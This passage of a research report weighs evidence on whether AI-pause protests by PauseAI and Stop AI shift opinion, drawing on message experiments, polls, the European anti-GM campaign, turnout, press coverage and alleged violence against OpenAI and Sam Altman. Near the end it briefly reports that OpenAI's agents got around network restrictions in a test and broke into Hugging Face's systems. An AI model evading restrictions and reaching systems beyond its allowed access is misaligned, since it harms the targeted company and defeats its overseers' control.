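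The experiment is more encouraging about polarisation than the M25 surveys. The statements mostly moved people away from their earlier views. The pessimistic one, for example, raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic. But the statements came from an invented politician who had no party and hadn't blocked any roads, and people may be less open to the same words from someone they already dislike.

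About two months later, the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. That fits the earlier experiments in which the effects of political messages faded within weeks. But with about 750 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the follow-up could easily have missed a remaining effect half the size of the original 6.7-point rise.

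The experiment was about AI's effect on the economy, and none of the statements mentioned extinction. It also took place before most of the events that have made Americans more worried about AI. Its most useful lesson for AI protest is that what people agree with and what they do can change independently, so an opinion poll won't show whether a march has recruited anyone.

### What happened after people heard about extinction

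A few researchers have measured reactions to the extinction message itself. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about existential risk from AI for many years. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

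*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Each person chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

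That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the ranges are wide and one step near the middle counts as 20 points. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their answer and none raised it.

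The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they were far more worried than most people from the start. They answered the second survey minutes after the speaker finished, perhaps sensing what he hoped to hear. The speaker and the moderator ran the study themselves, and there was no comparison group. The results show that a sympathetic newcomer who listens for an hour can become more worried. This gives some support to Thane's preference for calm explanation, but it may not apply to people who walk past a protest, since few of them would have bought a ticket to the talk.

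In an older test, from April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the risk, showed 300 Americans actual news items, such as a CNN interview and a Time article that called for shutting AI development down. On average, 24% said beforehand that laboratories should pause for at least six months, and 39% said so afterwards. The sample leaned heavily towards Democrats, there was again no comparison group, and people answered immediately. Public opinion has changed so much since then that the test is mainly of historical interest. It suggests that in the first weeks after the open letter, ordinary news about extinction won people over more often than it put them off, although support for a pause fell among those who saw one of the Fox News items.

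In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different complaint from some critics, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. They showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a cause of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout, as the message ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues would suggest.

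This should make it easier for extinction campaigners to work with people who care about bias or jobs, because the two groups don't need to compete for public concern. It is still unclear how they would share reporters' attention and politicians' time, which are more limited.

### Extinction or a broader coalition

The strongest reason to lead with extinction is that it explains the demand for a pause. If the next generation of AI systems might kill everyone, it makes obvious sense to stop training them. Other worries about AI lead to other policies. Existing models can replace some workers, so a pause wouldn't save those jobs, and a government might reasonably offer retraining or unemployment benefits instead. Parents who fear what chatbots do to teenagers may want age limits. None of these policies would stop a company from training a larger model.

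The polls suggest that extinction is also a more familiar idea than many campaigners fear. But people can believe in the risk and see no way to affect it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the Associated Press poll, compared AI with the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A message about extinction alone might frighten him without getting him to take part, while one about trucks might bring him to a meeting, where he would have to decide whether he also wanted a pause.

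Jobs are the obvious focus for a campaign that wants many supporters, since 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce employment. However, Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement increased support for intervention in general much more than for any particular policy. They also cite research in which political messages about protecting workers were less effective when the threat was AI than when it was immigration or offshoring. In another experiment they cite, workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own job. This affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A campaign about jobs may work better if it shows people AI doing their own work than if it warns about the economy.

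The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, and Trippenbach and colleagues regard children's safety as a concern for both parties. A campaigner is therefore unlikely to go wrong with the wording. But concern for children leads to rules for chatbots, which are further from a halt to training than the measures suggested by any of the other issues.

Limits on data centres are closer to a pause, because companies need data centres to train larger models. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about 60% of Americans support limits on new ones, whatever their party. A national limit could slow AI development considerably. But many opponents are worried about water and electricity prices, and a company could satisfy them by building somewhere else or paying for its own power. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t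 Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "distinct channels" of opposition to AI. If so, a person who is worried about one won't automatically care about the other.

Suppose 100 people will march against extinction and 300 others will join if the march is also about jobs. A politician is more likely to notice the joint march of 400, and she responds by offering a retraining fund. The 300 have won something and may stop protesting, while the 100 are left with a law that does nothing about existential risk, as Leicht fears. If all the marchers had agreed beforehand to demand a pause, the fund wouldn't have satisfied most of them, but perhaps only 150 people would have come.

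Polls suggest that a coalition looking for a demand that suits everyone could choose mandatory safety standards, which 86% of Americans support and which are the most popular option whenever pollsters offer them. This would satisfy people who think such standards would prevent a catastrophe, but those who think only a pause would do so would gain a large movement for a policy they consider inadequate. They may also find it harder to ask for more once politicians believe they have dealt with the problem.

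The best compromise may be to recruit people through several concerns but make one specific demand, such as a halt to training more capable systems until independent evaluators can show they are safe. This demand resembles the option that 30% chose in the Quinnipiac poll, and it includes the independent standards that nearly everyone wants. Workers and parents would still need a reason to support it, and no message test has included one. Testing such reasons would be more useful to organisers than ranking themes again.

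### Nobody seems to have tested an AI protest directly

No published experiment appears to have shown people a protest about AI and then measured their support for AI policy. Researchers have tested how people respond to reports of protests about climate change, animals and race and, separately, to messages about AI.

In the message experiments, the speaker is a politician or a journalist, or there is no speaker at all, so they don't show how people would respond to the same message from a protester. People were less motivated by the same article about climate change when they thought a typical activist had written it. The pessimistic statement that raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points might therefore have less effect coming from a protester. It might also have more, if seeing ordinary people give up their time to protest convinces viewers that the worry is sincere.

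The climate experiments don't provide the missing number either, because nearly everyone in them already knew about climate change. AI is now familiar too, and most Americans worry about it, but many have never connected that worry with a demand to stop training new models. A protest could lead them to make that connection, or to associate the demand with people they dislike. Which happens more often is still unknown, even for small, lawful marches.

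## Case studies of the campaign against genetically modified crops and of the AI protests since 2023

Without an experiment on AI protest, the most direct evidence is the record of the protests themselves, but it covers little more than three years and mostly small crowds. The European campaign against genetically modified crops also began with a few activists opposing a new technology that large companies wanted to sell, and its results can be observed over decades.

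### How Europe turned against modified crops

In the 1990s companies such as Monsanto began selling genetically altered seeds, such as maize that resisted insects. European environmental groups had questioned the technology since the 1980s, but most of the public knew nothing about it. Opposition then rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

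Policy changes followed in stages. From 1997 many European governments banned modified crops that the European Union had already approved. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new modified crop, which began an unofficial EU-wide moratorium that lasted several years.

In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests studied the campaign against genetically modified crops for lessons about AI. He spent 70 to 80 hours on its history, surveyed six historians, and found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Media coverage went to small groups, such as activists who took over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes and others who protested naked at the World Food Summit.

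Events outside the activists' control helped them. Bill Moyer, the strategist whose four roles for activists PauseAI borrows, used the term "trigger event" for a shocking, widely reported incident that suddenly shows the public a serious problem. Europe had three such events within a year. In March 1996 the British health secretary warned of a possible link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people. Modified crops began to arrive in Europe the same month, and in February 1997 the public learned of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Newspapers wrote more about the crops, and in a more hostile tone, although none of these events was evidence that modified food was dangerous.

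Europeans' recent loss of faith in their regulators also mattered. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* describes an earlier scandal over HIV-contaminated blood transfusions, in which courts in several countries convicted officials. During the mad cow crisis, the British health secretary said the risk from eating beef was "now likely to be extremely small". People who distrusted that assurance had little reason to accept a similar one about modified soya.

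The campaigners also had powerful allies. Green parties sat in several national governments, and consumer groups, farmers and religious groups joined the coalition. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to act. By one account, the frozen-food chain Iceland was the first to do so, in March 1998. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* puts Marks & Spencer first, in March 1999, and describes Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco following one after another.

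### How much credit the protesters deserve

Historians agree that the campaign against genetically modified crops won but give different reasons. Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary factor. Researchers on social movements had mostly studied whether the state was open to pressure, and she thinks they should study the same question about companies. For example, a supermarket chain that drops a modified ingredient can usually buy an unmodified one for little more, and once one chain has done so, the others look careless.

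*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* gives more weight to luck. It concludes that "peculiar circumstances" allowed campaigners to mobilise consumers and block the European Commission's plans for a time, and calls this a rare achievement in EU policymaking. The American case supports that reading, because activists there opposed many of the same crops from the same companies, yet American farmers now grow modified crops on more than 70 million hectares. European governments could impose their own bans and obstruct decisions in Brussels, so activists had more places to apply pressure. Moral objections to interfering with nature also had more influence in Europe.

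The campaign is also imperfect evidence for lawful protest, because some activists destroyed crops in trial fields, often at night and without telling reporters. In one count, 33 of 50 attacks on trials in Britain were covert. Security for a single wheat trial cost an extra £180,000, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Destroying crops counts as violent protest, which PauseAI and Stop AI both rule out, and nobody can say how much of the campaign's success depended on it.

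The EU's rules on genetically modified crops have hardly loosened, even though much of the public fear behind them has faded. According to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, 63% of people in the EU worried about modified ingredients in 2005, 66% in 2010 and 27% in 2019. The surveys listed different numbers of risks and covered different member states, so part of the fall may come from the method. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* reports that two modified crops, a maize and a potato, won approval for commercial growing in Europe in 22 years. Nine countries effectively banned the maize, and a court later annulled the potato's approval.

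A rule can survive after the public stops worrying, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a lasting pause on AI. But the crops campaign may not have produced good policy. The scientific consensus is that genetically modified food is safe, and one reader of the 2023 comparison objected that most plant biologists consider Europe's restrictions a mistake. The campaign shows that a small movement can stop a profitable technology across a continent, but not that such a movement will pick the right technology or notice if it is wrong.

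### What has changed since 2023

The researcher was only 50 to 60% confident that the campaign against genetically modified crops was a useful parallel. He was less sure of his conclusions about AI, on which he had spent about ten hours. Three years later, some of those conclusions are better supported than others.

He was right that the public would be receptive, and Americans have since become more worried about AI. He was also right that a small protest can get a lot of coverage. His example was a protest at University College London in May 2023, when Sam Altman spoke there. The BBC and Time both reported it, partly because Altman had met the prime minister the day before and editors already wanted a story about AI.

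His judgement about money is out of date. He thought biotechnology companies had probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies were then spending, and that activists had beaten them anyway. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. In August 2025, a single network supporting the AI industry, Leading the Future, launched with more than $100 million, although that money is for elections rather than lobbying, and $140 million bought more in 2000 than it does now.

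The lack of political allies was his main reason for pessimism. In a survey of 120 experts on protest, 67% thought a sympathetic government was at least quite important to a movement's success, and in 2023 it was unclear whether any policymaker supported a pause. Some now do, including Sanders and Casar, whose bill would halt advanced AI development, so the obstacle is smaller. But it remains, because neither belongs to the governing party and President Trump opposes slowing down.

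He also doubted that campaigns aimed at companies could stop AI development, and has seen no reason since to change his mind. AI companies were accepting losses in pursuit of much larger future profits, so a boycott would not hurt them much. They also sell directly to millions of users, so there is no intermediary, like a supermarket, that can quietly change its supplier. He thought public pressure could still win smaller changes. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military project to analyse drone video, the company announced that it would not renew the contract, though that pressure came from staff it needed to keep rather than from the public.

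He was too pessimistic about alliances with people who care about AI's present harms. He expected artists to join and critics of biased algorithms to stay away, partly because some of those critics dismissed the risk of extinction as a distraction. Pull the Plug has since brought several of these groups together on one march in London. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, still thinks such alliances are a mistake. He told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm the movement. His example was the argument over how much water data centres use, a subject many of the London marchers brought up.

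Perhaps his most contentious advice was to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice. He argued that anger at a culprit moves people more than an abstract danger does, and that AI protesters were too ready to blame a "race" instead of the companies in it. Anti-GM activists had called Monsanto "Monsatan". PauseAI has taken the opposite approach and cut its tie with PauseAI US over attacks on the character of AI developers. No message test has compared the two approaches. Blaming a villain could help bring more people to protests, but engineers at the AI companies might stop listening.

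### How many people came

Crowds at AI protests in London have grown from a very low base. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* gives an estimate of 300 at the busiest point of the joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. On 21 November, hundreds marched to Downing Street with PauseAI UK, according to Anews.

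Protest turnout in San Francisco shows no clear trend. Goldman mentions a march there by Stop the AI Race in March 2026 but doesn't give its size. The San Francisco Chronicle counted more than 200 people in July. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) reported about two dozen people at a September rally on the last day of Dreamforce, a software industry conference.

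| Protest | Turnout | Who gave the number |
|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer for the peak, Pull the Plug for the day |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times |
| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | About two dozen | Torrez |
| London, 21 November 2026 | Hundreds | Anews |

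These numbers are too rough to calculate a growth rate. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and a Thursday-morning rally outside a conference tends to draw fewer people than a weekend march. But the London figures are evidence against the sceptic's claim to Elmore that a movement that hadn't grown for many months was unlikely to start growing.

Of the two large marches, the November one is more informative about the appeal of the extinction message. In February, the organisers had support from Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres the same weekend, and many marchers cared mainly about art, jobs or the environment. The march had evidently reached people outside the AI world, since a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated AI news that week, yet the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following it. In November, PauseAI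 UK organised alone, and placards read "AI is an extinction threat" and "Just don't build AGI". Hundreds of people still came, so in London at least, the extinction message can now draw a crowd of that size without help from other causes. Other London protests are many times larger.

Elmore told a podcast in 2024 that the crowds are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If so, the movement has to recruit from the wider public to grow, and the people who know the subject best will be a shrinking share of its representatives.

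### Hunger strikes outside the laboratories

In September 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India began hunger strikes against the development of superintelligence. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Climate activists in several countries had fasted to make governments listen, but these strikers asked the companies themselves to stop.

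Trazzi had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought it was too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that a company feels pressure when someone gets attention by "coming every day, by actually being annoying". He cited Gandhi's fasts as his inspiration.

Neither Transformer nor Goldman reports a reply from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In July 2026, marchers outside both companies' offices were still asking their chief executives to stop training larger models, so the hunger strikes had not won their demand. The Belgian politicians in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment responded most to the size and unity of protests, whereas a hunger strike shows great commitment from very few people. Company executives may respond differently from politicians, but one person fasting gives them little reason to think that customers or voters are about to turn against them.

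The strikes may have helped the movement more than they advanced its demands. Trazzi pointed to the attention his fast received in the press and online, and within months he was leading a group that brought over 200 people out to protest in San Francisco. He might have founded the group without the fast. Still, recruiting one energetic organiser benefits a movement this small, and neither an opinion poll nor a count of company statements would measure that benefit.

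### How reporters told the story

Nobody seems to have analysed coverage of AI protests systematically, as Mayrhofer and colleagues did for climate groups in Germany. In a handful of articles, reports on marches differ visibly from reports on crimes, but so few articles can't replace a systematic study.

Reports on the marches mostly present the marchers' own explanations. Hindustan Times, drawing on the Chronicle, describes students, AI professionals and long-time residents walking through San Francisco in July while people on restaurant patios filmed them. It explains the group's proposal in some detail, including the idea that researchers now making models more capable could move to narrower applications and to safety. After the November march, Yeni Şafak quoted three protesters at length on extinction and added that AI systems had recently shown abilities many people had not expected.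 A reader would probably conclude that the marchers had some reason to worry.

The shortest reports leave out what the protesters demand. In a summary of the Dreamforce rally, Torrez said people came "to express their disapproval of artificial intelligence", which could describe people who hate chatbots or people who want a treaty on AI training. Thane worries about first encounters like this, where a viewer can't tell what the protesters want even though the wording isn't hostile.

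Reports on alleged threats and violence focus on what kind of people the campaigners are. After a threat closed OpenAI's offices in November 2025, Politico ran a newsletter about Stop AI with the word "unhinged" in its headline. In April 2026, Fortune published *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), whose full headline also called the suspect an "AI doomer". Critics also call people who warn about extinction "doomers", so the headline grouped a man whom prosecutors accuse of attempted murder with professors who sign open letters.

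Some publicity had little to do with marches or violence. In November 2025 Altman was on a San Francisco stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a member of Stop AI's legal defence team handed him a subpoena for the trial of activists who had blocked OpenAI's doors. The incident made national news and may well have reached more people than the blockades did. But the story was again about a confrontation, and a reader could easily finish it without learning why the activists had blocked the doors.

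### Lawmakers and laboratory staff

None of these reports documents a lawmaker who changed position because of an AI protest. Politicians also hear from researchers, donors, voters and lobbyists, so crediting a protest would require evidence such as a legislator's account of why she acted, or a comparison between randomly chosen offices that campaigners visited and offices they did not.

The evidence about staff is just as limited. AI professionals joined the July march in San Francisco. One participant, Aleesa Carbo, was a student and a fellow at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. She said her work had been moving towards safety, but did not say that protest had caused this. She doubted that demonstrations alone were enough, and hoped they would lead people to contact their representatives.

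*From Streets to Suites*, a study of how the German movement against biotechnology affected pharmaceutical companies, suggests how protest might affect staff at AI companies. Protest weakened the position of managers who championed the technology, divided the leadership and made investment seem more uncertain. Some companies then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany, while others did not, depending on how each made decisions.

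An outsider would have missed the early stages of this, because a company can look united while the head of one project is losing arguments about next year's budget. AI companies may therefore have changed internally after a march or a fast without saying so, but their silence isn't evidence that they did. In the German case, the companies turned away from domestic projects in particular, which should worry a movement that wants a worldwide halt. An AI company that meets determined protest in San Francisco could similarly put its next project somewhere else.

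According to the 2023 comparison, AI protesters are unusual in having sympathisers inside the companies they oppose. Anti-GM activists had none at Monsanto. Those sympathisers can easily support a march, and Stop the AI Race's proposal even offers them other work, but a threat to kill people in their building would probably drive them away.

### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and murder people. No attack took place. Kirchner disappeared and had not been found by July 2026, so the claims about what he said and intended remain allegations.

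According to Goldman, the episode followed an argument within Stop AI in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. The group expelled Kirchner and then, fearing what he might do, warned OpenAI and the police. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence.

Stop AI's members took its rule against violence seriously enough to report a founder to the authorities, but the group had also been led by someone its own members came to regard as dangerous. Elmore could fairly say that the episode justified her decision to throw out both founders over illegal tactics. But one case can't show that civil disobedience leads to violence. Reichstadter, the other founder, also has a long record of breaking the law for political causes, and he was jailed that December for allegedly violating an order to stay away from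 OpenAI, but these reports contain no accusation of violence against him.

The episode fairly clearly damaged Stop AI. Goldman writes that the group's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner vanished. Nobody has measured whether PauseAI also lost supporters because of the episode, or whether it made OpenAI's employees less willing to listen to any campaigner.

### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

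At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, police say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives.

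State prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors added weapons and explosives charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison.

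The district attorney calls the incident at Sam Altman's home a "targeted attack", while the suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, calls it a "property crime, at best" and attributes it to a mental health crisis, according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reported that Ward also accused prosecutors of exploiting her client's illness to please a billionaire. The judge ordered the suspect to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released.

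Police also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence that she was involved in the attack.

At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but the defence wasn't asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had ruled on whether he carried out the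 attack or on his state of mind.

### What the accused had to do with the protest groups

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years before the attack. PauseAI said none of his 34 messages on the server explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote that "it's time to actually act", which a peaceful campaigner might also have written. PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation, and Elmore pointed out that her American group uses separate channels to organise.

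He had also visited Stop AI's online forum. The group says he introduced himself there and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. Both groups have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but nothing reported from the court so far contradicts their accounts, and prosecutors have not accused either group of anything.

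Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that they share responsibility. She accepts that Elmore never advocated violence, but argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose. She also argues that the lockdown five months earlier should have been a warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He compares them with the Luddites, the English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

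Weiss-Blatt's argument is mainly about the message, and protest is only one way of spreading it. She names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for a book. If warnings of extinction drove this man to violence, lectures, podcasts and open letters could have done the same, and Thane's plan to start with newspapers and podcasts would be as dangerous as a march. Her claim can't be tested on one suspect, particularly when his lawyer says he was psychotic. A proper test would compare people who spend time on such forums with similarly anxious people who don't.

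The campaigners' reply has the same weakness. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Her hope is reasonable, but if the prosecutors are right, the suspect had found both groups, including one that would have welcomed him to a sit-in, and chose a firebomb anyway. We don't know how many others found a peaceful outlet and stayed peaceful, because they don't make the news.

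Altman, like Weiss-Blatt, connected the attack with language. Hours afterwards, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to calm their rhetoric as well as their tactics. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

The moderate groups risked guilt by association. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiments could easily tell the violent group from the peaceful one. In April, however, articles about a crime mentioned PauseAI and Stop AI together, though the man who committed it belonged to neither group. That comes closer to the situation Leicht fears, in which the public can't tell campaigners apart. Elmore expects this to improve as people learn more about AI, because it will then be harder to "paint [all of us] with one brush".

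Pollsters could have measured the damage from the attack by asking the same people about PauseAI and a pause in AI development in March and again in May, but no survey discussed in this report was done this way. Pew found plenty of concern about AI in June 2026, after the attack, but didn't ask about the campaigners.

Three months after the attack, more than 200 people marched through the city where it had happened to the offices of the company it had targeted, so it evidently didn't frighten everyone off. But turnout is only partial evidence. It doesn't measure how many people considered joining and decided against it, or what the far larger number who were never going to march think of the cause, which also matters.

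### The events of 2026 that hide any effect of protest

If a survey in December 2026 found that support for a pause had risen since the spring, PauseAI's marches would be only one possible cause. In July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI company staff published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay calling on the industry to pace its development. Any of these events could have changed more minds than marches of a few hundred people.

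The breach is the clearest example so far of what Moyer meant by a trigger event, and unlike mad cow disease, it involved the technology in dispute. It could also have directly increased both turnout at the marches and support for a pause, whereas rain on the day of a march directly affects only turnout. If people were alarmed in July and marched in November, larger crowds and greater support would appear together even if the crowds persuaded nobody.

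There may be no correct answer to what share of such a rise the protesters caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the breach alone would have raised support for a pause by 4 points, and that protest alone would have had no effect because nobody was paying attention. Together they raise it by 6 points, because reporters covering the breach can find people outside OpenAI with a clear demand. The rise would have been 2 points smaller without the protesters and 6 points smaller without the breach. Those contributions add up to 8 points, which is more than the whole rise, so the credit can't be divided neatly between them.

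The crops campaign raises the same difficulty. Activists had criticised modified food for years before mad cow disease made people listen, and the disease alone would not have given anyone a reason to stop buying modified soya. Elmore's defenders made the same point about Germany and Fukushima to argue for keeping a small group going. That argument is hard to refute because, until an accident happens, a group that is achieving nothing would look the same as a useful one.

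The staff letter and Amodei's essay are the hardest to interpret, because campaigners had been trying to influence the people who wrote them. In February, marchers in London asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. Seven months later, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, which falls short of a pause but moves in that direction. Protests outside Anthropic's offices may have made that easier to write. The breach, his own staff, or what he knew about Anthropic's next model may also have prompted him. The order of events fits all of these explanations, and only he and the people around him could say which is closest to the truth.

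The same events make harm just as hard to detect. Even if the firebombing drove away many sympathisers, support for caution could have risen through the summer because the breach won over more people than the attack lost. An upward trend therefore doesn't show that the attack did no damage, since support might have risen further without it.
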